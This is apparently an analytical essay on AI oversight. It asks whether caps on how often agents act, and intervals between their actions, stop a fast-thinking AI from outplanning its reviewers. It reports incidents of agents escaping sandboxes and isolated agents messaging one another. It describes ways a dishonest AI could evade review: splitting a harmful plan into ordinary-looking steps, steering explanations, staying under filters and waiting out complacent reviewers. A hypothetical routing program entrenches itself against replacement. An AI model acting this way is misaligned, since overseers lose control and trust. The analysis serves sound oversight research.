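### Cases on the border

So far, it has been fairly clear which steps were actions. But several of the things agents do most often are hard to classify, partly because it isn't always clear where the system ends and the outside world begins.

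#### Running code in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can run without affecting anything else. When an agent uses one to multiply two large numbers, it could in principle have found the answer by reasoning, so the run looks like thought. When it tests software whose behaviour it doesn't know, it learns something new, and the run looks more like an experiment.

An interval between actions would limit both kinds of run if the operator classed them as actions, but it would greatly slow the agents' work. Under a ten-minute interval, the coding agent that runs its tests after every edit could run them only six times an hour. If the operator classed the runs as thought, only a limit on computation would restrict how often the agent could test. A cap measured in tokens would miss most of that computation, because a 200-token program can perform billions of operations.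 The thinking budget would also have to count computation on the sandbox's processors.

Classing sandboxed code as thought also assumes that the sandbox is secure. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. A run that leaves its sandbox is an action, whatever the operator called it beforehand, so an operator who lets agents run code freely still needs a separate limit on what leaves the sandbox.

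#### Searching the web

A search counts as an action because of the information it brings in, but it can also affect the outside world. The query goes to someone else's computer and may contain confidential material. Just opening a link can confirm an order or cancel a subscription.

A cap on the number of actions can easily include searches, but a research agent limited to opening six pages an hour is close to useless. If searches count as thought, the agent can gather unlimited information between two permitted actions, and the overseers lose a record of what it searched for. A cap on reach is a reasonable compromise, where the agent can freely open sites on an approved list but must pass a check before opening any others.

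OpenAI tried a stricter version in a training task that IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes. The agent had to identify a person from biographical clues, and its internet traffic was supposed to go to a stored copy of the web. Searching a stored copy brings in information but sends nothing out, so it is about as harmless as a search can be. On 20 September 2026, however, an agent in the task reached a public chatbot on the live internet, which OpenAI's safety case had assumed it couldn't do. The same search request can be nearly harmless or make contact with the outside world, depending on where the request goes.

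#### Writing to memory

Many agents keep notes in a file to read later. If only the agent that writes the notes can read them, writing them changes nothing outside the system and counts as thought. An action limit therefore wouldn't apply, but a thinking budget would if it covered all the decisions that the notes connect.

The classification changes if another agent can open the file. Osogami mentions intermediate results that a different agent later retrieves, perhaps without knowing that they came from an earlier run. A shared notebook like this is a slow messaging system. It makes sense to class private notes as thought and shared notes as actions, but overseers who don't log private notes lose an easy way to follow a long plan as it develops. Requiring an interval between shared notes also slows down honest teamwork, such as when one agent tells the next what remains to be done.

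#### Starting another copy

A copy without tools adds only computation, which a cap on the number of copies would limit, so launching one can reasonably be counted as thought. A copy with tools, however, may get its own allowance of actions. Suppose an agent has 50 permitted actions and uses all of them to launch copies, each of which gets another 50. If every copy does the same, the third generation has 125,000 members.

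One remedy is to count the launch as an action and require approval for it. This is little trouble when launches are rare, but it is a nuisance for agents that routinely split a job among a dozen helpers. It is simpler to make copies share their parent's allowance. If an agent uses one of its 50 actions to start a helper, the two of them have 49 left to share, and it no longer matters much whether the launch itself was thought or action. The operator still has to track which copies belong together.

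#### Messaging another agent

The same difficulty arose in July 2026, during a test of OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Over time, the agents came to use most of these exchanges to share information and ideas.

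Each message was an action by the agent that sent it, because it left that agent and brought the recipient information it didn't have, such as the result of something another agent had tried. If we treat the 1,200 agents as a single system, the messages look more like thought, because they stay inside the group, much as a fact stays inside a person's head when they recall it and use it in their reasoning.

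The boundary the overseers relied on is a better guide to whether the messages were thought or action than the messages' content, since an exchange of ideas would be expected in either case. OpenAI had meant to keep each agent separate, so messages between agents crossed a boundary that was part of the controls, and on that basis they were actions. If a developer had built the 1,200 agents as a team and controlled what the team as a whole could do, it would be reasonable to treat the same messages as thought.

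Counting messages as actions doesn't help much if the limit applies to each agent separately. Each agent sent about 58 messages on average. Even if every agent had to wait ten minutes between messages, 1,200 agents could have sent 7,200 an hour and finished the exchange in about ten hours. A cap on the group's total would have stopped the exchange, as would a cap on reach that let each agent write only to its own workspace.

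If a developer treats messages within a team as thought, an action limit doesn't cover them, and the team can plan at full speed between permitted actions. The developer would then need a thinking limit on the whole team, covering its total throughput and the number of copies. But a strict interval between messages would remove most of the reason for having a team. It would also interfere with Osogami's own safeguard for agents without a central controller, which requires them to report their actions to one another.

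#### Advising a person

An AI that only answers questions can still affect the world if people act on its answers. Osogami gives three examples. Lawyers filed a court document that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A professor insisted on failing students after ChatGPT falsely claimed to have written their papers. A woman lost €830,000 after AI-generated photos and news articles convinced her that she was dating an actor. Two of these were mistakes and the third was a fraud, so none involved an AI pursuing a plan through people. But they do show that text and pictures alone can cause real damage.

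A chatbot has no action limit if its advice counts as thought, however many people follow it, but a required ten-minute wait between actions makes conversation impossible if every answer counts as one. The person who receives the advice can serve as an approval gate, since nothing happens until they act. This works for a cook who asks for a recipe and can taste the result. It works less well for a manager who asks which of two suppliers to trust and has no other source of information, because the system that proposes the action also shapes the manager's judgement about whether to approve it.

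A cap on reach fits advice better than an interval does. An operator could let a system answer individual questions freely but require a review before it sends the same recommendation to a million people. The cap would still miss a single piece of bad advice to a very powerful person.

### OpenAI draws the line at tools

OpenAI had to settle many of these cases quickly in 2026. Immediately after the July incident, it paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or, as Help Net Security also reports, use tools that could reach the internet. The pause covered runs with these abilities whether or not they had used them. The company later restored a more restricted way of executing code and assessed other workloads one by one before letting them resume.

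After the events of 20 September, it broadened the limit, pausing "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS. The wording doesn't make clear whether training without tools also stopped. Inference, however, clearly had to stop only for models that could call tools, so models that only produced text could keep reasoning at full speed.

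Drawing the line at tool use has a large practical advantage, because an agent's tool calls pass through the harness and an operator can switch them off without judging whether a particular search or program is harmless. A broad definition of tools would cover sandboxed code and web searches. It would also cover writing to memory, launching copies and messaging other agents when the agent needs a tool for them. OpenAI had already used a similar line for its monitoring, which inspects the model's internal activity at every token but applies to work that involves tools.

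The line is also crude, because it treats a calculator and a payment system alike and leaves out advice, which a model can give without using a tool. Leaving out advice may have mattered little for models in a research environment, where few people were likely to follow their suggestions, but it would matter more for a chatbot with millions of users.

Few companies could keep such a rule for long, since agents need tools for most of their useful work. OpenAI resumed internal inference and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on 1 October. By OpenAI's count, that was 11 days after the pause began. The Straits Times reports that the company had by then tightened its security and barred access to the internet.

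## The argument that a slow-acting AI still outplans its overseers

Most action limits are looser than OpenAI's pause on tool use because they let a system act occasionally. A system with plenty of time to think before each action may need only a few actions. The argument that such a system still outplans its overseers has five premises.

1. An action limit leaves the AI free to think between actions.
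2. More thinking yields better plans.
3. The AI knows enough about the world for its plans to hold up there.
4. The plan fits within the permitted actions.
5. The overseers can't use the interval between actions to close the gap.

The premises that more thinking helps and that the AI knows enough are factual claims about models and the world, and they come next. The other three depend largely on how people set up the limit and the oversight.

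### Two senses of outplanning

An AI outplans its overseers in a weak sense if it produces better plans than they would for the same task. A delivery firm's routing program may do this every morning, and the dispatcher welcomes it. In a stronger sense, an AI outplans its overseers if it reaches an outcome they would have blocked had they understood the plan. Suppose the routing program aimed to avoid being replaced, and over several months arranged the routes so that no other program could take over without severe disruption. The dispatcher would have objected to this plan, but saw only a series of sensible routes.

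The first three premises are enough to show that the AI outplans its overseers in the weak sense, but not in the strong sense. A plan can be better than anything the overseers would have produced even if it takes a hundred actions and the AI is allowed only six, or if the overseers study every line before they allow it. For the AI to outplan them in the strong sense, the plan must also fit within the permitted actions, because otherwise the AI never reaches the outcome. The overseers must also fail to catch up, because if they understand the plan in time and have the power to block it, they will.

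The strong sense doesn't require a better planner, though. A bookkeeper can embezzle for years without being smarter than the directors if none of them reads the accounts. A very large lead in thinking makes this outcome more likely, but inattentive overseers can be enough. Evidence about what overseers manage to check therefore matters at least as much as evidence about the AI's speed.

People still do much of the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This doesn't show who would have planned better. If Claude does outplan its users in the weak sense, the sessions suggest that it does so mostly when deciding how to carry out a task.

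### Does the AI think while it waits?

The first premise is false by default in the simplest kind of agent. If the harness holds a command for ten minutes, it doesn't query the model during that time, so the model does no reasoning. The agent in the earlier example could spend 60,000 tokens on each command only because its operator let it reason for the whole interval.

Usage figures suggest that agents seldom run for long between human messages. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds without human input. The longest stretches, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. At 50 tokens per second, an agent could generate 2,250 tokens in 45 seconds and 135,000 in 45 minutes, or fewer if it spent some of that time running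 commands.

An action limit permits thinking between actions, but someone still has to supply the computation. An operator could add a thinking limit by suspending the model, and any helper copies it had started, until the next action is allowed. This limit would also need a budget for thinking before each command, since the model could otherwise reason for a day before sending one.

Operators have a commercial reason not to suspend the model. If an agent may act only once a day, each action matters more, so the operator gains more from letting the model think it through. The first premise is therefore a reasonable assumption when an action limit is used alone, but an operator can make it false by suspending the model and accepting some loss of quality.

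### The arithmetic of the interval

Suppose the AI does think throughout the interval between actions. Let *s* be its thinking speed as a multiple of a person's, *n* the number of copies, *h* the number of human reviewers and *T* the length of the interval in hours. For each action, the AI has *s* × *n* × *T* person-hours of thought and the reviewers have *h* × *T*. The ratio is *s* × *n* / *h*, which doesn't depend on *T*.

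An AI that thinks fifty times as fast as a person and runs in twenty copies gets 1,000 person-hours of thinking in a one-hour interval between actions, while five reviewers get 5. In a 24-hour interval, the AI gets 24,000 and the reviewers get 120, so the ratio is still 200. The operator could bring it down to one by hiring 995 more reviewers, but not by lengthening the interval.

The 24-hour figure also overstates the reviewers' time, because they don't work around the clock. Five people each working an eight-hour day have 40 hours between them, which puts the ratio at 600. If the interval includes a night or a weekend, the AI keeps thinking while the reviewers are off.

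#### When a longer interval helps

A constant ratio of hours doesn't settle how far apart the plans are in quality. That depends on how quickly quality improves with thought.

If quality grows with the logarithm of time, each doubling of the hours adds the same amount. Going from one hour to 24 gives the AI and its overseers the same number of doublings, so the gap between them stays at the logarithm of 200. If quality grows with the square root of time, the gap becomes almost five times as wide. The longer interval doesn't help the overseers catch up in either case.

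Limiting how fast an AI acts does help if the quality of plans levels off with more planning time. Suppose the quality of a plan after *t* person-hours is 1 − exp(−*t*/50). A perfect plan scores 1, and a plan that took fifty person-hours scores about 0.63.

| Interval | AI's person-hours | Reviewers' person-hours | Quality of AI's plan | Quality of reviewers' plan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
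| 10 seconds | 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 minute | 17 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 16 minutes | 267 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 24 hours | 24,000 | 120 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Between one hour and 24 hours, the gap falls from about 0.90 to 0.09, because the AI has nothing left to improve while the reviewers are still getting better. If the reviewers work eight-hour days, they reach only 0.55 after a day, and the gap is 0.45.

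In the top half of the table, lengthening the interval from ten seconds to a quarter of an hour makes the gap between the AI and its overseers much wider, because neither gets far in ten seconds. The longer interval also cuts the number of actions from 360 an hour to about four, which may well justify the wider gap. But an operator who wants to give people time for review needs an interval long enough for them to finish, because on this curve a moderate interval gives the AI nearly all the benefit of thinking and the reviewers almost none.

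The calculation also assumes that both curves level off at the same height. If the AI can think of things that people can't, as Bostrom's quality superintelligence could, the reviewers' curve might flatten at 0.6 while the AI's continued to 1. The gap would never fall below 0.4, however long the interval was. Only experiments can show which curve fits a given kind of task.

#### What the figures leave out

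Extra copies add less planning capacity than the formula implies. If a fifth of the planning has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, twenty copies do the work of about four. Under the same assumption, five reviewers do the work of just under three, so the ratio falls from 200 to 75.

The speed multiple of 50 is an assumption, too. Aguirre's estimate of human pace would make it about 7 for a model at 50 tokens per second and about 100 for one in Ultrafast mode. With a multiple of 7 and the discount for copies, the ratio is about 10. All of these numbers are based on equating an hour of the AI's thought with an hour of a person's, which overstates the AI's progress on some problems and understates it on others. A model may get nowhere on one problem however long it reasons, and may solve another at once from what it learned in training.

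These corrections change the size of the ratio a great deal, but they don't make it depend on the interval.

The formula also counts the whole interval as time for the reviewers to work on the AI's plan. This simplification matters for the choice of limit, because under a plain interval the reviewers may not have the plan. They are looking at the last action while the AI prepares the next one. If the AI must instead submit each action a day before it takes effect, the reviewers have that day to examine a proposal the AI can no longer improve. The AI can still use the day to think about later steps, so the delay doesn't remove its lead, but it does let the reviewers spend their time on the action that is about to take effect.

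### Plans made of acceptable steps

An agent that acts once a day can take 365 actions a year. Whether that is enough to carry out a harmful plan depends on how many steps the plan needs and whether each step can pass as ordinary.

People have long made plans whose steps each look harmless. Banks in the United States must report cash deposits above $10,000, so people who want to avoid the report split their money into smaller deposits. Checking each deposit more carefully wouldn't have worked, because there was nothing wrong with any of them. The law now makes the splitting itself an offence, and banks look for the pattern across days and accounts. Osogami's case for capping the length of action sequences also rests on the possibility that actions which look harmless one at a time can add up to a harmful plan.

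An AI with a real job can also hide its plan easily, since many actions serve the job and the plan equally well. Each of the routing program's routes, for example, got parcels delivered. Overseers who check whether each action has a reasonable purpose will keep finding that it does.

Still, limits can lengthen a plan until it is hard to hide. If the refund agent may send at most €100 every ten minutes, it needs 10,000 refunds and about ten weeks to misdirect a million euros. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, independently of the others. A ten-step plan then goes unnoticed 90% of the time, a hundred-step plan 37% of the time, and a thousand-step plan less than once in 20,000 times. In practice the steps aren't independent, because a reviewer who accepted the first refund will probably accept the next for the same reason. Long plans are therefore more likely to go unnoticed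 than these figures suggest.

A tight cap on the number of actions makes a plan harder to hide, because each action has to achieve more and so tends to be more conspicuous. Some outcomes can't be reached without a step that almost anyone would notice, such as moving all of a company's reserves at once. If the overseers require approval for that step, the AI can't reach the outcome using only permitted actions, however long it has planned. The premise is much more plausible for outcomes that build up gradually, such as the firm's growing dependence on its routing program, where no single step is an obvious place to require approval.

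The argument is also more plausible when people carry out most of the AI's plan. Writing a report that recommends reorganising a department counts as one action, but hundreds of employees may then spend a year making the changes. Like an uploaded program, the report can lead to far more activity than the action count shows, but here people do the work at their own pace and believe they made the decision.

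An AI that is allowed few actions can rarely correct its plan when events don't go as it expected, because each correction uses up one of those actions. This limits the AI less if it can predict the world well.

### Whether checking is easier than planning

The last premise is that the overseers can't make up for the AI's advantage in planning. The obvious reply is that they don't have to plan as well as the AI, because they only have to check its plan, which is often far easier. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but checking 83 and 97 takes only one multiplication. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most believe that some of these problems have no quick method of solution.

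If checking a plan takes a tenth of the work of making it, the effective ratio falls from 200 to 20. For the reviewers to keep up, checking would have to take a two-hundredth of the work, so that a person could check in twelve minutes what took another person a 40-hour week to plan. That is quite possible for a sum or a timetable.

Checking an answer is much less likely to be easier than finding it when the task is to judge a plan. Multiplying two numbers can confirm that they meet a condition someone wrote down beforehand, but an overseer wants to know whether a plan has any effect she would object to, including effects nobody thought to list. One bad effect is enough to reject the plan, but to approve it with confidence she has to rule out all of them. Chess has both kinds of checking. Even a weak player can confirm that a move forces checkmate in two by going through the replies, but checking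 that a quiet move is the best on the board takes about as much skill as finding it.

An honest AI can help its overseers check its plan by explaining it, pointing out the risky steps and answering questions. A dishonest AI would use its explanation to draw attention away from what it wanted to hide. With 1,000 hours to think against the overseers' 5, it could also draft many versions of the plan and discard those likely to raise questions. Overseers would therefore find it hardest to check the plans of the AIs they have most reason to worry about.

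Overseers can refuse whatever they don't understand, an advantage that doesn't depend on how long they have to think. If reviewers at an approval gate reject every plan that baffles them, the AI gains nothing by outplanning them in the weak sense, though useful plans are also lost. An interval or a delay lets the action through by default, so the fifth premise can easily be true there. At a gate, it is true only if the reviewers are also willing to approve things they haven't understood, as people with a long queue and a deadline often are.

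### What people at Anthropic can keep up with

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attention had become the bottleneck for what the company's agents produce. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, so the worked example's ratio of four copies to each reviewer is plausible.

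Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports the study's finding, in the Fortune article *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. At that rate, an agent waits four minutes for every minute it works, and would finish in a fifth of the time if people answered instantly.

Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, a Spanish-language report on the study, explains these numbers. The agents in interactive sessions were waiting for new instructions. The agent hours include the running time of helper agents and exclude waits longer than 30 minutes, while the human hours assume a 40-hour week. A ratio of six agent hours to one human hour doesn't mean that agents did six times as much useful work.

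The 80% figure shows that people work far more slowly than agents, but it doesn't measure how well people check the agents' work. An agent that has finished its task and is waiting for its user to return from lunch hasn't evaded oversight. It does no harm while it waits, and in an ordinary session it does no planning either, which counts against the first premise as a description of how people use agents today.

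The study's estimates of reading time are more relevant. In his blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) gives the time an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week.

| Department | Hours to read a week of agents' output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
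| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

As Hochstein points out, a week has only 168 hours, so the engineers couldn't read it all even if they never slept. The estimates are based on a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, or about 5.6 tokens per second. A single copy writing 50 tokens per second is nine times as fast, and one writing at Ultrafast's 750 is 135 times as fast. Compared with human reading speed, at least, a speed multiple of 50 is within the range of current models.

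For the engineers, the agents' output is about eleven times what one person could read in a working week. This is much lower than 200, but it assumes that the person reads the text only once and does no other work. Checking code for a hidden purpose also takes far longer than reading prose at 250 words a minute. However, nobody needs to read everything. A manager doesn't read every message her staff send, and much of what an agent writes on the way to a result is probably of no interest once the result is available.

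The review load is also growing. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports figures from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which show that the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If a colleague could review one engineer's daily code in ten minutes in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much with the same care would take seven and a half hours.

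So far, there is no clear sign that this has let more ordinary mistakes through. Diario TI reports that the study compared code written by people and by agents on several signs of later correction or deletion, and found no difference. This is mildly reassuring about bugs but gives little evidence either way about strong outplanning, because nobody would have a reason to correct code that does its job and also serves some other purpose.

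Anthropic is also an unusual company, as the study acknowledges. It builds the agents, its employees know them well, and it has a commercial interest in showing how much the agents produce. Overseers elsewhere may have fewer agents to follow but may also be less able to judge what those agents are doing.

#### Why attention slips

Pressure to move quickly, as well as workload, can make reviewers miss things. One Anthropic employee, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible". If sessions could run up to five times faster without waiting for a person, the delay from each pause is easy to see, but its benefit is noticeable only when something goes wrong.

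The agents also make it hard for reviewers to tell which requests deserve attention. Hochstein quotes an engineer whose agents' trivial requests sound as urgent as their serious ones. Five reviewers who spend most of their hours on trivial requests have much less than five hours per interval left for the one that matters.

People also relax when a system has a good record. An Inc. Russia news report on the study cites a Drexel University professor who calls this a hidden risk of adopting AI. The system may work reliably for months, and employees learn that their checks rarely change the result. Automation researchers call the resulting tendency to miss problems automation bias. When a plan is made of acceptable steps, each one that turns out well makes the next check a little more casual. A slow-acting AI that can wait for reviewers to lose interest doesn't need to fool them while they are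 still alert.

### Overseers with AI tools

The other reply to the fifth premise is that overseers can use AI too, as they already do at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues describe employees who build tools to see what their agents are doing and monitor pipelines of agents. This "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, according to Diario TI. Hochstein mentions agents that sort other agents' requests and agents that review one another's output. Rai reports that Claude reviews code and helps automate safety audits.

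Suppose the five reviewers also have *m* checking copies that run at *u* times human speed. The ratio becomes *s* × *n* / (*h* + *u* × *m*). If the checkers match the planner, with twenty copies at fifty times human speed, the planner has 1,000 person-hours for every 1,005 on the overseers' side, so it no longer leads in thinking time. The checking uses about as much computation as the planning did. If checking is easier than planning, fewer copies would be enough.

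Giving the checkers as much time as the planner helps only if they are competent and on the overseers' side. A copy of the planner understands the plan, but it may share the planner's blind spots, and it probably shares any unwanted aim the planner acquired in training. An older, weaker model is less likely to share that aim but more likely to miss the plan's purpose. People could test the checkers on plans with known flaws, but a checker that finds those may still miss flaws that people wouldn't have thought of.

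Most tools also leave the final decision to a person, so they work as filters. A filter that passes on 5% of what the engineers' agents write would cut the reading from 424 hours a week to about 21, which is tedious but manageable. But the overseers never see the other 95%, and a planner that can predict the filter only has to keep its steps within that 95% to avoid review. A filter can also have gaps, like the flaw in OpenAI's systems that could have hidden hundreds of actions from monitoring.

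Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how well they oversee their agents' actions, how much of their research AI performs, and how they allocate computing power. To test the fifth premise directly, a company could plant harmful plans made of ordinary-looking steps among its agents' real work and record how many the overseers, with all their tools, catch before the interval ends. It could then lengthen the interval and see whether they catch more.

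## What experiments show about slower thought and slower action

The second premise, that more thinking yields better plans, is easier to test than the others because every plan in a game has a result. Researchers have limited how fast an AI acts in some games and how fast it thinks in others, though hardly any were studying oversight. An AI that thinks more slowly also tends to act less often, so it takes some care to tell whether the slower thinking or the less frequent action made the difference.

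### AlphaStar with fewer actions

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, so a player who issues commands faster has an advantage even with a mediocre strategy. DeepMind capped how fast AlphaStar could act to make its matches against people fairer. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a monitoring layer that let through at most 22 non-duplicate actions per five seconds, or 264 a minute.

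AlphaStar then played on the game's online ladder, under anonymous accounts, against people who had agreed to take part. It finished above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The cap held it to about a human pace. AlphaStar averaged between 183 and 211 effective actions a minute, as counted by the game, depending on which of the three factions it played. The human players averaged between 165 and 205, with much higher peaks.

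DeepMind also trained versions with tighter and looser caps, in a simplified setup with one map and one pairing of factions. It gave each version an Elo rating, using 11,000 games against a fixed group of test opponents. If two players' Elo ratings differ by *d* points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Cap, relative to AlphaStar's | Actions per minute | Elo | Expected score against the version with the normal cap |
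|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 | 9% |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 | 33% |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 | 49% |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 | 32% |
| No cap | no limit | 1,392 | 30% |

Halving the cap cost four points, which is next to nothing. At a quarter of the cap, the agent would still take about a third of the points from the normal version. Only at a tenth, or one action every 2.3 seconds, did it fall far behind. (The formula that Vinyals and colleagues print in their methods has *e* where the usual one has 10. With *e*, the first three expected scores would be 27%, 42% and 50%, so the tight caps would look less costly.)

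The looser caps made the agent worse, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that it may have spent its training perfecting fine control of its units instead of learning a wider range of strategies. If they are right, a moderate action limit pushed the agent towards strategy, roughly as someone worried about a slow-acting AI would expect. But this explanation is only a guess, and it concerns what the agent learned in a fixed amount of training.

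The experiment provides little evidence about deliberation, because AlphaStar chooses each action with a single pass through a neural network and doesn't search ahead. The agents with tight caps therefore didn't use the spare time to think harder. Their results show that a player can do well with few actions when its skill is already in the weights. An agent that searched ahead while it waited might have lost less at the 10% cap, but DeepMind didn't train one.

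The cap also limited only the number of commands, not how many units each command could control. A single command can go to any subset of the player's units, so 26 actions a minute is enough to move a whole army 26 times in that minute.

### The dispute over bursts of speed

An earlier version of AlphaStar beat two professional players in December 2018, winning all ten games. DeepMind said it played at a speed similar to a person's, but many observers objected that it won by controlling its units faster and more precisely than any person could.

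Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found from the recordings that Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz acted faster than AlphaStar in their second game. MaNa averaged 270 actions a minute and AlphaStar 180. Over the busiest five seconds, MaNa reached a rate of 615 a minute and AlphaStar 495.

MaNa's bursts, however, came early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, where nearly every command counted. AlphaStar seemed to save much of its allowance for the moments that decided the game. Korzekwa also went through 15 games between professionals and found that their peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350 actions a minute. He couldn't confidently identify any player who went above 450 in combat without padding. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five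 seconds on six occasions.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics assumed. Vinyals and colleagues later acknowledged that the demonstration version was "less restricted in how often it could act" than the one that played on the ladder. The demonstration version also saw the whole map without moving a camera. A prototype that had to move the camera lost to MaNa in a further game, but Korzekwa notes that it had trained for only half as long.

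The ladder results are therefore much better evidence that AlphaStar could win without superhuman speed than the demonstration was. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, the other professional who lost to the early version, found that the later one no longer felt superhuman in its control, although he was by then a member of the team. The dispute also shows that a system with a modest average rate of action can still be far too fast for people during the few seconds that matter, and a limit that counts actions over a long window allows this.

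### GPT-3.5 with slower thought

Leong tested slower thinking in a text version of StarCraft II. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, read a summary of the situation, reasoned about it and wrote a list of orders. Leong simulated slower thought by delaying the model's responses while the game kept running. The model and its prompts stayed the same, so its answers to a given situation should have been as good as before.

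A response normally took 6.2 seconds. Leong added delays of between one and five times that length and played ten games at each setting, always against the game's weakest built-in opponent.

| Added delay | Time per response | Wins out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 seconds | 10 |
| 100% | 12 seconds | 10 |
| 200% | 18 seconds | 9 |
| 300% | 25 seconds | 7 |
| 400% | 31 seconds | 2 |
| 500% | 37 seconds | 0 |

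With ten games per setting, the results in the middle of the table depend heavily on chance. Seven wins out of ten is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The overall decline is too large to be luck, though. Even the normal delay hurt the model's results against better opposition. The model won about half its games against a "hard" opponent when the researchers who built the text version paused the game until it responded, but it won none when Leong ran that match in real time.

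Leong held that the model's thinking remained good and that it lost because it responded too late. The log he published only partly supports this. Almost 14 minutes into a losing game, the model described the situation as the early game, though a typical match lasts about ten minutes. It had more than 12,000 unspent minerals and an army of 32 workers. Delay would produce some of this, because a player who issues few orders can't spend its money, but mistaking the stage of the game is a plain error of judgement.

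The test also can't separate the effects of slower thinking from those of slower acting. A model that needs 37 seconds for each list of orders issues about a sixth as many lists as one that needs six, so Leong slowed both at once. The test is realistic, because the same would happen to any agent under a thinking limit in a fast-moving setting, but it doesn't show how much of the loss came from stale decisions and how much from making fewer decisions.

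A commenter under the post raised a more serious objection, that GPT-3.5 had never been trained to play slowly and so played as if it were fast. A model trained at that pace would use a strategy suited to it and play better. The commenter warned that such tests would systematically make slowed systems look safer than they are, and suggested training agents from scratch at many different speeds, in a game simple enough to make that practical. Leong replied that more advanced reasoning models might infer that they were too slow and adapt without special training. Researchers have since tested both ideas, at least indirectly.

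### Worlds that wait for the model

Researchers can measure how much of a model's failure comes from delay by giving it the same task with and without a running clock. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 tasks in which timing matters, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games. In one, the model has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. In another, it has to steer a moving snake to five apples.

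With the paused clock, the simulation stops while the model thinks. With the wall clock, it runs in real time. With the token clock, it advances one second for every 64 tokens the model generates, so the speed of the provider's servers makes no difference.

With the world paused and the models set to reason at length, Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks. In real time, Opus 5 fell to 14% and Gemini to 24%. The real-time figures come from the first of three runs, and the averages over all three are similar.

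| | World paused | 64 tokens per second | Real time (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, less reasoning | 62% | 44% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5, more reasoning | 70% | 30% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, less reasoning | 60% | 54% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, more reasoning | 70% | 34% | 25% |

Tang and colleagues compared six models in this way, and more reasoning helped all six when the environment paused while they reasoned. They call the effect of more reasoning in real time mixed, partly because Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a model built for quick responses, improved from 6% to 8% in the first run. Averaged over the three runs, however, all six models, including that one, did worse with more reasoning, by about 3 to 7 percentage points. With 150 attempts per setting, no single drop is very convincing, but all six models are unlikely to have done worse by chance. Three other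 models, which Tang and colleagues ran only in real time, gained about one percentage point with more reasoning.

In one failure, in a board game with ten seconds for each move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the deadline but still spent 12.5 seconds rechecking its coordinates. That counts against Leong's hope that a reasoning model would notice it was too slow and adjust.

Tang and colleagues varied the token clock, which works like a cap on serial speed. With less reasoning, Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks at 32 tokens per second, 44% at 64, 56% at 128 and 62% when thinking took no time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 rose from 22% at 32 tokens per second to 58% at 128. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 54% and 60% throughout, presumably because it used few tokens before each action. So the same limit on thinking speed can greatly reduce one model's performance and barely affect another's. Since Opus 5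 had recovered most of its loss by 128 tokens per second, a service that runs at several hundred might let a model reason at some length in real time with little loss of performance, if the network is quick enough.

Tang and colleagues also had 27 people attempt the tasks. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best agent 32%. People acted every 0.9 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On the websites, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, succeeded 52% of the time and people 7%. Tang and colleagues think people needed longer to make sense of unfamiliar rules, even though they had unlimited time to read the instructions beforehand. Slow action was a severe handicap in the games, where reflexes decided the result, and a much smaller one on the websites, where the task was mainly to understand a page of conditions.

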